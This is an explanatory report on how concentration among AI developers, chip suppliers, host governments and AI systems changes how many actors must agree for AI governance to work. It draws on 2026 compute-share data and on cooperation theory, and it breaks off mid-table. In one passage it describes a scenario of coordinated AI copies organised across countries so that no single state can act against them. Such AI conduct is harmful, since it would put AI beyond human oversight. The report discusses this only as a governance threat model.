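# How the number of actors affects the governance of transformative AI and digital minds

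## What counts as an actor and how concentration changes the count

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers the laws, treaties, company policies and informal norms that shape how people build and use AI systems. Most of these rules work only if several parties go along with them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), coalitions usually deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries can, because the risks are global. How hard it is to form a coalition may depend on how many members it needs. If a few firms, cities or countries came to account for most AI development, or most digital minds (computer systems capable of experiences), how many parties would have to agree before a rule worked?

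People who write about AI disagree on whether the number of actors is small, so we can't assume that having only a few will make AI easier to govern. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, describes the number of actors in AI development as large and growing, and lists labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, who mostly expected companies in a few powerful countries to produce the first decade's digital minds. These views could both be right, because the paper counts everyone who takes part in AI development, while the survey was about who will produce most digital minds.

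### The basic terms

An actor is a person, organisation, state or AI system that makes its own decisions and whose choices can change the outcome that a rule is meant to govern. A research lab that takes orders from its parent company is not a separate actor, because the parent decides. A hobbyist with one graphics card decides freely but has no effect on whether anyone trains a giant model, so a rule about giant models can ignore hobbyists. A rule about the misuse of open-weight models probably has to take hobbyists into account, because anyone can download and run those models.

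Political scientists often treat states as the actors. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) presents a theory of international institutions that covers any actor with intentions, including firms and interest groups, but it sometimes limits the analysis to states because they shape nearly all the important institutions. Limiting the analysis this way is riskier for AI, because companies build most of the systems.

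Actors coordinate when they adjust their choices to one another, with or without an agreement, to reach a result that none would reach alone. Two companies are coordinating if each holds back a release because it expects the other to do the same, even if they have never spoken.

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a change of that size would look like. The number of actors therefore depends on how the term is interpreted. Many organisations might be able to build AI that can do a wide range of office jobs, but perhaps only a few could pay to attempt AI that can take over most of science.

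Two definitions of "digital mind" are in use. Caviola and Saad mean any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which includes simulated brains as well as AI but excludes systems that only behave as if they feel something. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, defines the term by outward traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. Under this definition, a system with several of these traits is a digital mind whether or not it has experiences. This report usually uses the narrower definition, which requires experience.

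An instance is one running copy of a model or of an emulated brain (a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular brain's behaviour). Neither an instance nor a digital mind is automatically an actor, since a system could suffer without having influence over anything. An AI agent could also bargain shrewdly without feeling anything.

### Developers, states, suppliers and AI systems

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists many parties that shape advanced AI, including labs, the hardware supply chain, governments, standards bodies and the media. The narrower question of whose agreement a rule needs involves counting four main things.

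One way to count actors is to count developers, the organisations that train the models. However, some of Caviola and Saad's participants noted that in public-private partnerships and long development chains it may be unclear who the main producer of a digital mind is. For example, one company might train a model, another adapt it, and a third run a million instances. A rule about whether to create such a system would then need the first company's cooperation, while a rule about how to treat the instances would need the third's.

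Counting states usually gives fewer actors than counting developers, because one government can bind every developer on its territory. Concentration in a city would matter for the same reason, since ten separately owned data centres moved there would still have ten owners but would all answer to the same government.

Suppliers of key inputs, such as advanced chips, can reduce the count further. If only one firm makes a part that every developer needs, that firm or the government that regulates it can stop developers who never agreed to stop. But the supplier has to be willing to lose the sales, and the power lasts only until somebody finds a substitute.

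AI systems add to the number of actors only if they make their own decisions, and even then it's not clear what to count. Shiller describes one model, running on one cluster of chips, that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller's estimate would include all hundred, because it is based on users' relationships. Someone negotiating a safety rule might count only the company that runs the cluster. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, raise the possibility of populations of copies with identical motives, which might behave as a single actor however many there were. They add that an organisation of such agents could spread across several countries and so withstand the actions of any one state. Counting only states would then miss an actor that no state controls.

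### The effective number of actors

A plain count treats a giant and a minnow alike. Political scientists ran into this problem with party systems, where a parliament may have two large parties and a dozen tiny ones, and in 1979 Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed a measure that weights parties by size. Casal Bértoa, in *Effective Number of Parties*, uses it for a database of European party systems. Applied to actors in general, the formula is

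N = 1 / Σsᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share held by actor i, as a fraction of the whole, and Σ means "add up over all the actors".

Suppose three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of an industry. The squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6, so the industry is as concentrated as one with 2.6 developers of equal size. Three equal developers would give exactly 3. The blog Election Updates explains that the sum of the squares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Economists use this index to measure market concentration.

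The same industry can have a different effective number of actors depending on whether one counts developers, states or suppliers. If the developers with 50 and 20 percent are in one country and the developer with 30 percent is in another, the countries' shares are 70 and 30 percent, and the effective number of states is 1/0.58, or about 1.7. If all three developers buy their chips from one supplier, the effective number of suppliers is 1. The result also depends on what the shares measure, since a company with half the computing power may have a tenth of the customers.

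Trinity College Dublin's reference page *Effective number of parties* warns against using the effective number as a stand-in for the actual number, and cites a demonstration that a system of three, eight or twenty-three parties can have a value of 3.00. Similarly, if the developer with 20 percent of the invented industry were split into twenty with 1 percent each, the number of developers would rise from three to 22, but the effective number would rise only from 2.6 to 2.9.

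The formula can also mislead in the other direction. With shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the effective number is about 1.9, close to the value for two evenly matched rivals, even though one developer has seven times the share of each of the others. The effective number is a good summary of concentration, but it does not show how many actors must sign an agreement.

### The number depends on the task

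In the same industry of 22 developers, two large and twenty small, governments might want to ban a kind of training that they consider too dangerous. If any of the 22 could carry it out, the ban holds only if all of them comply, along with anyone outside the industry who could acquire the means to do it. Market share is irrelevant, because a developer with 1 percent of the market can break the ban as thoroughly as one with 50 percent.

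If the two largest developers adopt a shared standard, such as a common format for reporting accidents, it covers 80 percent of the industry, which may well be enough to make it useful. Published research on how to make AI systems safe is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and one rich and willing developer could fund it alone. So in the same industry, the ban needs 22 parties, the standard needs two and the research needs one, and none of these counts matches the effective number of 2.9.

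In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Hirshleifer (1983) made a general version of this point by separating three rules for how individual efforts combine into a public good. Under the summation rule, the efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort sets the level for everybody, so each person has a veto, as when each maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts.

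The economist Scott Barrett later sorted global problems in much the same way in his book *Why Cooperate?*. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, gives some of his examples. One capable country could build a system to deflect an asteroid, while protecting the ozone layer requires some or most countries to cooperate, and eradicating polio requires all of them to.

Hirshleifer found that, compared with the summation rule, people's failure to contribute enough is much milder under the weakest-link rule, where a task needs everybody, and worse under the best-shot rule, where it needs a single volunteer. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions. People who neglect their part of a task that needs everybody lose the benefit themselves and cannot rely on the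 others to make up for it, whereas everyone can wait for somebody else to act when one person's effort is enough. Anomaly describes the same temptation for goods like asteroid defence, where each government would rather have another country pay if it can afford to.

But this may not carry over well to a ban on dangerous AI. In Hirshleifer's chain, the person who shirks suffers along with everyone else. A developer that breaks a ban may expect to make a fortune, or may think the danger is exaggerated. In either case, knowing that it could defeat the ban alone no longer gives the developer a reason to comply, and each additional developer able to break the ban is another that must be persuaded or stopped.

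In *Minilateralism* (2009), the journalist Moisés Naím argued that diplomatic negotiations should include the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem, which he called the "magic number". For climate change, this was about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. For nuclear proliferation, it was 21, enough to include the countries with nuclear weapons and several other concerned powers.

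The climate figure makes sense because a deal that covers three quarters of emissions would achieve much of its purpose even if nobody else joined. The proliferation figure is harder to defend on the same grounds, because any country outside the 21 that built a bomb would defeat the purpose, however small the country. In this respect, a ban on a kind of AI would be more like a nonproliferation agreement than a climate deal, unless small developers lack the means to break it.

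### Three separate questions

The claim that concentration makes AI easier to govern combines three questions that have to be answered separately: whether concentration reduces the number of actors who must agree, whether having fewer actors makes agreement easier, and whether the agreement they reach is a good one.

Whether concentration reduces the number of actors is partly a matter of measurement. Researchers can measure who holds the chips, the money and the leading models, but they can't tell from shares alone which small holders could break a ban. Researchers have nothing comparable to measure for digital minds yet, so the evidence consists of forecasts and scenarios. Forecasts show what informed people expect, though Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who already consider digital minds likely or important. Scenarios can include possibilities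 that a forecaster would miss, such as copies that act as one, but they don't show how likely those possibilities are.

Theory is most useful for the question of whether having fewer actors makes agreement easier. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved that in a simple model only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a treaty that enforces itself. The limit depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. A proof like this shows what follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions may not hold in practice. Barrett's model, for example, assumes that all countries are alike. Mathematical models of AI races, in which developers trade safety against speed, also depend on their assumptions in this way.

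Experiments can vary the number of players and hold everything else fixed, but the stakes are usually modest. Real agreements have real stakes, but they differ in many ways besides the number of actors. When Koremenos and colleagues compared eight case studies of how states and firms design international institutions, only five tests of their conjectures concerned the number of actors, and four of those supported the conjecture. Fourteen tests concerned uncertainty, for instance about what other parties want or are doing, and thirteen supported the conjecture. They acknowledge that they had proposed more conjectures about uncertainty. Still, a small group whose members cannot tell what the others want or are doing may find agreement harder than a larger group whose members can.

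This evidence alone cannot show whether the agreement is good, because that depends on whose interests count. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) gives the example of climate talks limited to powerful countries, which would shut out the Maldives. Defenders of small-group deals reply that an undemocratic climate deal is better than none, and Naím would let other countries join later if they accept the original group's rules.

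Bostrom and Shulman warn that if companies find it easier to coordinate, they may form cartels that serve their own interests and help them resist regulation by the rest of society. At the extreme, a singleton (a world order with one highest-level decision-maker that can prevent any rival from arising) would need nobody's agreement. If a deal concerns how to treat digital minds, the parties most affected could number in the millions and have no say in it.

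## How many actors matter in AI development today

In late 2026, three companies had models at the top of the general rankings: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. About a dozen developers were within a year of them, five companies owned most of the hardware, and one company in Taiwan made nearly all the chips.

Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who buys, owns and uses the world's AI chips. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. The table shows the effective number of actors in each layer of the industry, calculated from recent shares.

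| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Computing power used by five US developers, December 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | 4.5 |
| Hardware owners | World AI computing power, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 7 to 9 |
| Chip designers | Computing power shipped by five designers, last quarter of 2025 | Nvidia, 66% | 2.1 |
| Chip makers | AI chips, 2025 | TSMC, about 94% | 1.1 |
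| Host countries | AI computing power since 2022 | United States, 72% | 1.8 to 1.9 |

### Developers at the frontier

The first row uses figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. The DeepMind estimate is uncertain because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between its AI lab and its other uses. But even at the top of Epoch's range for DeepMind, about 2.5 million, the effective number would fall only from 4.5 to 4.1.

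Counting only five companies caps the answer at five. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other uses such as the algorithms that choose posts and adverts. If thousands of small users shared that remainder, the effective number of users would be about 31. The five-company figure is more useful for a rule about training the strongest models, because most of the other users aren't trying to train models close to the frontier.

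Computing power doesn't guarantee the best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI described Meta as trying to catch up, even though it had almost as much computing power as Anthropic. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Three weeks earlier, it had ranked another Google model, open only to selected users, first. The lead changes so quickly that it seems fair to treat the three companies as level.

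### Six months behind, or a year

The next group is mostly Chinese companies that release open-weight models. How many of them count depends on the cut-off and the test.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for particular skills, with six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven in working out furniture assembly from photographs. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

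The measured lag of open models also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the real difference in ability.

An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind the best closed models and still score well below them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores from June 2026 and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed model at the time scored 60.

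So three developers are level with the frontier. Including those within six months of it adds Z.ai, based on the general index, and probably Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. If Meta and SpaceXAI are also within six months, the count is seven. The same cut-off might exclude every open-weight developer if the gap were measured on cyber capabilities or private benchmarks.

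The best open-weight developers fall within a one-year cut-off on all of these tests. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* refers to six leading AI companies in China. If all six qualify alongside the five American companies, the count is eleven, and one or two others may also qualify.

Counting only the organisations that train models leaves out the people who run them. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but storing its 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each takes about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Only people who can buy or rent a server can run such a model, which is a large group but excludes most hobbyists.

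If the three leaders agreed to withhold a dangerous ability, they might therefore keep it out of general circulation for only four to ten months. An open-weight developer outside the agreement could then release a model with the same ability, unless it too had a reason to hold back.

### Owners, chip companies and countries

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Meta had roughly 10 percent, which leaves about 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The effective number of owners is between 7 and 9 however those three divide their share, as long as every other owner is small.

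Because OpenAI and Anthropic are tenants, a rule that binds the big cloud companies reaches them too.

Fewer actors matter in chip design. Voronoi's *Ranked* shows that in the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Nvidia's lead may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

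More companies are designing AI chips, but this won't increase the number of manufacturers, at least for now. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), all the big cloud companies now design their own chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that nearly the entire supply passes through TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 percent of chips in 2025. Three companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

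Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Poleg charted the models in Epoch's database and found that these two countries accounted for nearly all of the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on how it is measured. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the total, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise the share to about 8 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. China is not a close second in hardware by any of these measures, yet Chinese developers are only months behind on most tests, so counting actors by hardware alone would understate their importance.

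### What lowers the number

Few organisations can raise the money needed to stay at the frontier of AI development, and the cost is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at $35 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

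Money may not be enough either, because chips are scarce. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. If they split that 80 percent evenly and every other user were tiny, the effective number of users would drop from about 31 to about 3. Epoch doesn't treat this as a forecast. It expects the two companies' growth to slow at some point unless the whole industry builds faster.

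New companies can still enter, but they tend to depend on established ones. FutureSearch noted in October 2026 that the new lab Ineffable Intelligence had signed only one computing deal, with Google's cloud business. An entrant like this increases the number of developers without increasing the number of hardware owners.

AI chips are scarcer in China. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

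AI that helps develop the next AI could also widen the gap. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

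Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader advancing at the same pace, and the leader then doubles its pace. A year later, the follower reaches a level that the leader passed eight months earlier, so its lag has doubled even though it never slowed down. This assumes that the follower gets no help from AI, which is unrealistic when it can use open-weight models or pay for access to the leaders' products. The lag would grow mainly if the leaders kept their best research models to themselves.

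### What raises the number

Open weights let an organisation start from a model someone else paid to train. Training a model to a given level of ability is also getting cheaper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

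Cheaper training also helps the leaders, who can put the savings into a stronger model. It mostly lowers the cost of matching last year's best models. I expect it to increase the number of developers within a year of the leaders much more than the number level with them.

Governments can add actors by funding them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes China as mobilising to catch up, and Gulf states as offering energy and capital to attract developers. A government can also strengthen a rival by exporting chips to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

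Training methods spread more easily than hardware. Companies publish some of them, and researchers who change jobs take others with them. When Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals in 2025, it offered top researchers very large pay packages. A company can't take back a method once a rival's staff understand it, though the rival still needs chips to use it.

### Host governments and local voters

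AI hardware is concentrated in a small number of places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle as the largest, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

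Fewer sites mean fewer host governments, but a site that uses as much electricity as a city also affects its neighbours, who often get a vote on it in the United States.

On November 3, 2026, voters in nearly every local ballot measure on data centres voted against them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cited CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

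These voters count as actors in decisions about where to build. They have much less influence over what a company trains, since a developer that loses a vote in one town can try another town, or the Gulf. Enough local refusals, though, could slow the growth of computing power even if no one had agreed to slow AI. They could also push the hardware into more countries, and a rule about it would then need the support of more governments.

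The chip supply adds two more host governments: Taiwan has jurisdiction over most of TSMC's factories, and the Netherlands over ASML.

### What market shares cannot show

Companies listed separately in a table may not be independent. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, but in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google also competes with Anthropic and rents it chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that outside investors or property developers may jointly own some of the hardware it attributes to a single technology company. An investor with large stakes in two developers could influence both, even though they would still be counted as two in the effective number.

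Shares don't show how much control a government has over a company either. Epoch puts Chinese buyers in one category but warns that this doesn't mean the Chinese government owns the chips. The state does sometimes have a direct stake in a company. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences owns 15.6 percent of the chip designer Cambricon.

A government can control a company without owning any of it. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites or apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a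 final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, so the draft doesn't turn China's developers into a single actor. But Beijing would make the final decision on whether a restricted model may run abroad, so another government would have to negotiate with Beijing as well as with the company. The draft could also affect open-weight models if the state began to refuse licences for new releases.

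Secret projects are the hardest to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because information about them is limited. A hidden project with a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need about 174,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold by then. Epoch's range of estimates for DeepMind's computing power alone is almost nine times as wide as the hidden project's total.

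## General theory of group size and cooperation

The number of developers, chip makers or governments matters for governance only if it affects how well they can cooperate. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how group size affects cooperation, usually with lobbies, price cartels and treaties in mind. Most of their results suggest that small groups cooperate better, for several unrelated reasons, but some suggest that two actors can cooperate less well than three.

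### Paying for something that everyone shares

People may all want a shared benefit and still prefer that somebody else pay for it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave the example of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. An owner who gave nothing to the campaign gets the rebate too, so each has a reason to give nothing. But one owner may have so much property that the rebate would be worth more to that owner than the whole campaign costs. Olson's condition for an actor to pay for a shared good alone is

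Fᵢ > C / V

where Fᵢ is actor i's share of the group's total gain, C is the cost and V is the total gain.

Suppose a piece of safety research would cost $15 million and save the AI industry $60 million. Any developer that gets more than a quarter of the savings would profit by paying for all of the research. Three equal developers would save $20 million each, so any of them would profit by paying, though each might wait for another to do it. Ten equal developers would save only $6 million each, so none would pay for it alone. But if one of the ten got 30 percent of the savings, it would save $18 million and would still pay. The size of the largest share matters more than the number of actors, and Olson thought that small groups of unequal members were most likely to get what they wanted.

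A group in which one member gains enough to pay for a collective good alone still gets too little of it. The paying member stops when the next dollar brings it less than a dollar, even if the group as a whole would gain much more. A developer that gets half the benefit of research stops funding it once an extra dollar is worth less than $2 to the industry, and one that gets a tenth stops at $10. The smaller members have no reason to add anything after that, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) found support for this in data from NATO and the United Nations, where larger members paid more than their proportional share. A large member can't easily get the others to pay more by threatening to cut its own contribution, because the cut would hurt it most.

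When no actor would benefit enough to provide a collective good alone, a few actors might still gain by providing it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that this subgroup faces its own collective action problem, which gets worse if its members resent those who benefit without contributing.

Small groups lose some of their advantage when members contribute time instead of money. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled rival groups that lobby for a prize. Each extra hour is a greater burden on a volunteer than the last, so a large group can reduce the total burden by spreading the work among more people. If the burden of an extra hour rises at least in proportion to the hours already given, the larger group is more likely to win, even when its members have to divide the prize. Esteban and Ray point out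 that if small groups were always more effective, rulers who divided their enemies to conquer them would have been making those enemies stronger.

Olson's theory predicts that rich groups that lobby with money will stay small and narrow. A handful of AI companies would fit that description. A volunteer movement opposed to them might become stronger as it gains members.

### Keeping an agreement that it pays to break

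Olson's actors mostly decide alone, whereas members of a cartel make a deal that each is tempted to break. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) worked out when such a deal can last. In their basic case, n firms sell the same product at the same cost, keep the price high and split the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, but then a price war starts and no firm makes a profit again.

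Whether cheating pays depends on how much firms care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ. A dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, so a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values next year's dollar at 90 cents. If the total profit per period is π, an honest firm expects

(π / n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

A cheat gets π once. Honesty therefore pays if

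δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep charging a monopoly price, firms need a minimum discount factor (the weight they give to future profits) of 0.5 if there are two firms, 0.67 if there are three and 0.9 if there are ten. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.6 could keep charging a monopoly price, but a third firm would bring the price down to cost. Adding a firm makes cheating more attractive because the cheat has more rivals to take customers from and each honest firm gets a smaller share.

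The same arithmetic that applies to cartels would apply to developers who agree to hold back a dangerous model, provided that whoever breaks the agreement takes the whole market. The result changes if cheating only lets an actor avoid its own costs. In a study published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, countries share the benefits of reducing pollution, and a country that cheats saves money on its own clean-up but takes nothing from the others. The threshold in that model is 0.5 however many countries take part. Having few actors therefore helps more when the winner takes nearly everything.

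Other features of a market can affect collusion as much as an extra firm. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if two firms face a 50 percent chance in every future period that a newcomer will enter and sell at cost, the discount factor they need to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the same as for three firms. A 25 percent chance that demand vanishes in any period has the same effect if the firms can't observe each other's prices and sales, because a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it.

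Fast innovation also makes price agreements less stable, because a firm that expects to leap ahead of its rivals has less to fear from their retaliation. Fast growth makes agreements more stable if no new firms enter, because future profits are then large compared with today's. The AI industry has fast innovation, fast growth and new entrants, so the number of developers alone is not enough to predict whether an agreement between them would last.

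### Settling the terms

The parties to an agreement have to decide what it says before anyone can keep or break it. If every pair has to settle its differences, n actors need n(n−1)/2 settlements, which is one for two actors, three for three, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty.

The number of conditions for stability also grows quickly with the number of rival blocs. A single bloc is stable only if it is profitable, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Several blocs are stable only if members also don't want to switch between them. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* counts three conditions for one bloc, eight for two and n² + 2n for n blocs.

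These formulas probably exaggerate the difficulty. Twenty governments don't usually hold 190 separate negotiations, because a chair can circulate one draft and collect everyone's objections. Ivaldi and colleagues call it intuitive that larger groups have more trouble coordinating, but they found little economic literature on the subject.

Patience can also make terms harder to settle. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models states that first bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. States that care a lot about the future are less tempted to cheat, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they expect the deal to last. Two patient governments might therefore spend years failing to reach an agreement on AI that they would be able to keep.

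### The unilateralist's curse

Small groups also have fewer members who could make a mistake on everyone else's behalf. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom could take a step that affects them all, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each actor takes the step if they estimate that its value is positive. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic actor, who may take a harmful step even if nearly everyone else realises it is harmful.

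If each of n actors has an independent chance p of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 14 percent for three actors and 64 percent for twenty. For the group of twenty to be as safe as the group of three, each member would have to cut its error rate to below 0.8 percent. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the actors' estimates typically miss by as much as the step's true harm, which gives each actor a 16 percent chance of error. With four such actors, the chance that at least one errs is about half.

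One of their historical cases shows how easily a count of actors can leave out the one that matters. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

The blog post *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the idea to ten imaginary organisations that want to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds. AI companies announce a new kind of system that is more likely than earlier ones to deserve moral consideration. Each organisation must decide whether to make digital minds a national political issue now or wait for better science. Waiting would probably lead to better policies, but they might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. In this scenario,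 waiting is the right choice, and each organisation has a 90 percent chance of recognising this. Nine decide to wait, but the tenth politicises the topic for all of them.

Although none of the ten organisations is selfish or unusually careless, each has a 10 percent chance of judging wrongly, so the chance that all ten judge correctly is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The post suggests that organisations criticise their own plans and ask others to do the same. If this cut each organisation's error rate to 3 percent, the chance of avoiding the mistake would rise to about 74 percent. The post also describes a campaign that no organisation could start alone but any two could start together. At the 10 percent error rate, the chance that at least two of the ten would wrongly favour it is about 26 percent, compared with 65 percent when one is enough.

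Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse can guard against it without talking to each other. An actor's decision to act makes a difference only if all the others hold back, and if they do, it has probably misjudged something. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious actors should be in a simple case where their estimates of the benefit are typically off by 1 unit. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 units, and with four actors the threshold rises to 1 unit. If everyone followed this rule, adding actors would do much less damage.

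The formula describes a curse only when the act is harmful. If the act is good, such as exposing a fraud, the same formula gives the chance that at least one actor does it, which rises with the number of actors. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone, and adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is weaker for irreversible acts, because nobody could correct a mistake.

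### Getting everyone to agree

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any member of a group can block a good plan, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If each actor independently accepts a proposal with probability q, the chance that all n accept is

qⁿ

With q at 90 percent, this gives 73 percent for three actors and 35 percent for ten.

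Real negotiators can raise q by changing the terms or paying a reluctant party to join. But a party that knows the others can't proceed without it may refuse in order to get a better offer.

The table compares the results for groups of different sizes.

| Actors | Lowest discount factor for a price cartel | Pairs | Chance that at least one wrongly acts (p = 5%) | Chance that all accept (q = 90%) |
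|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 10% | 81% |
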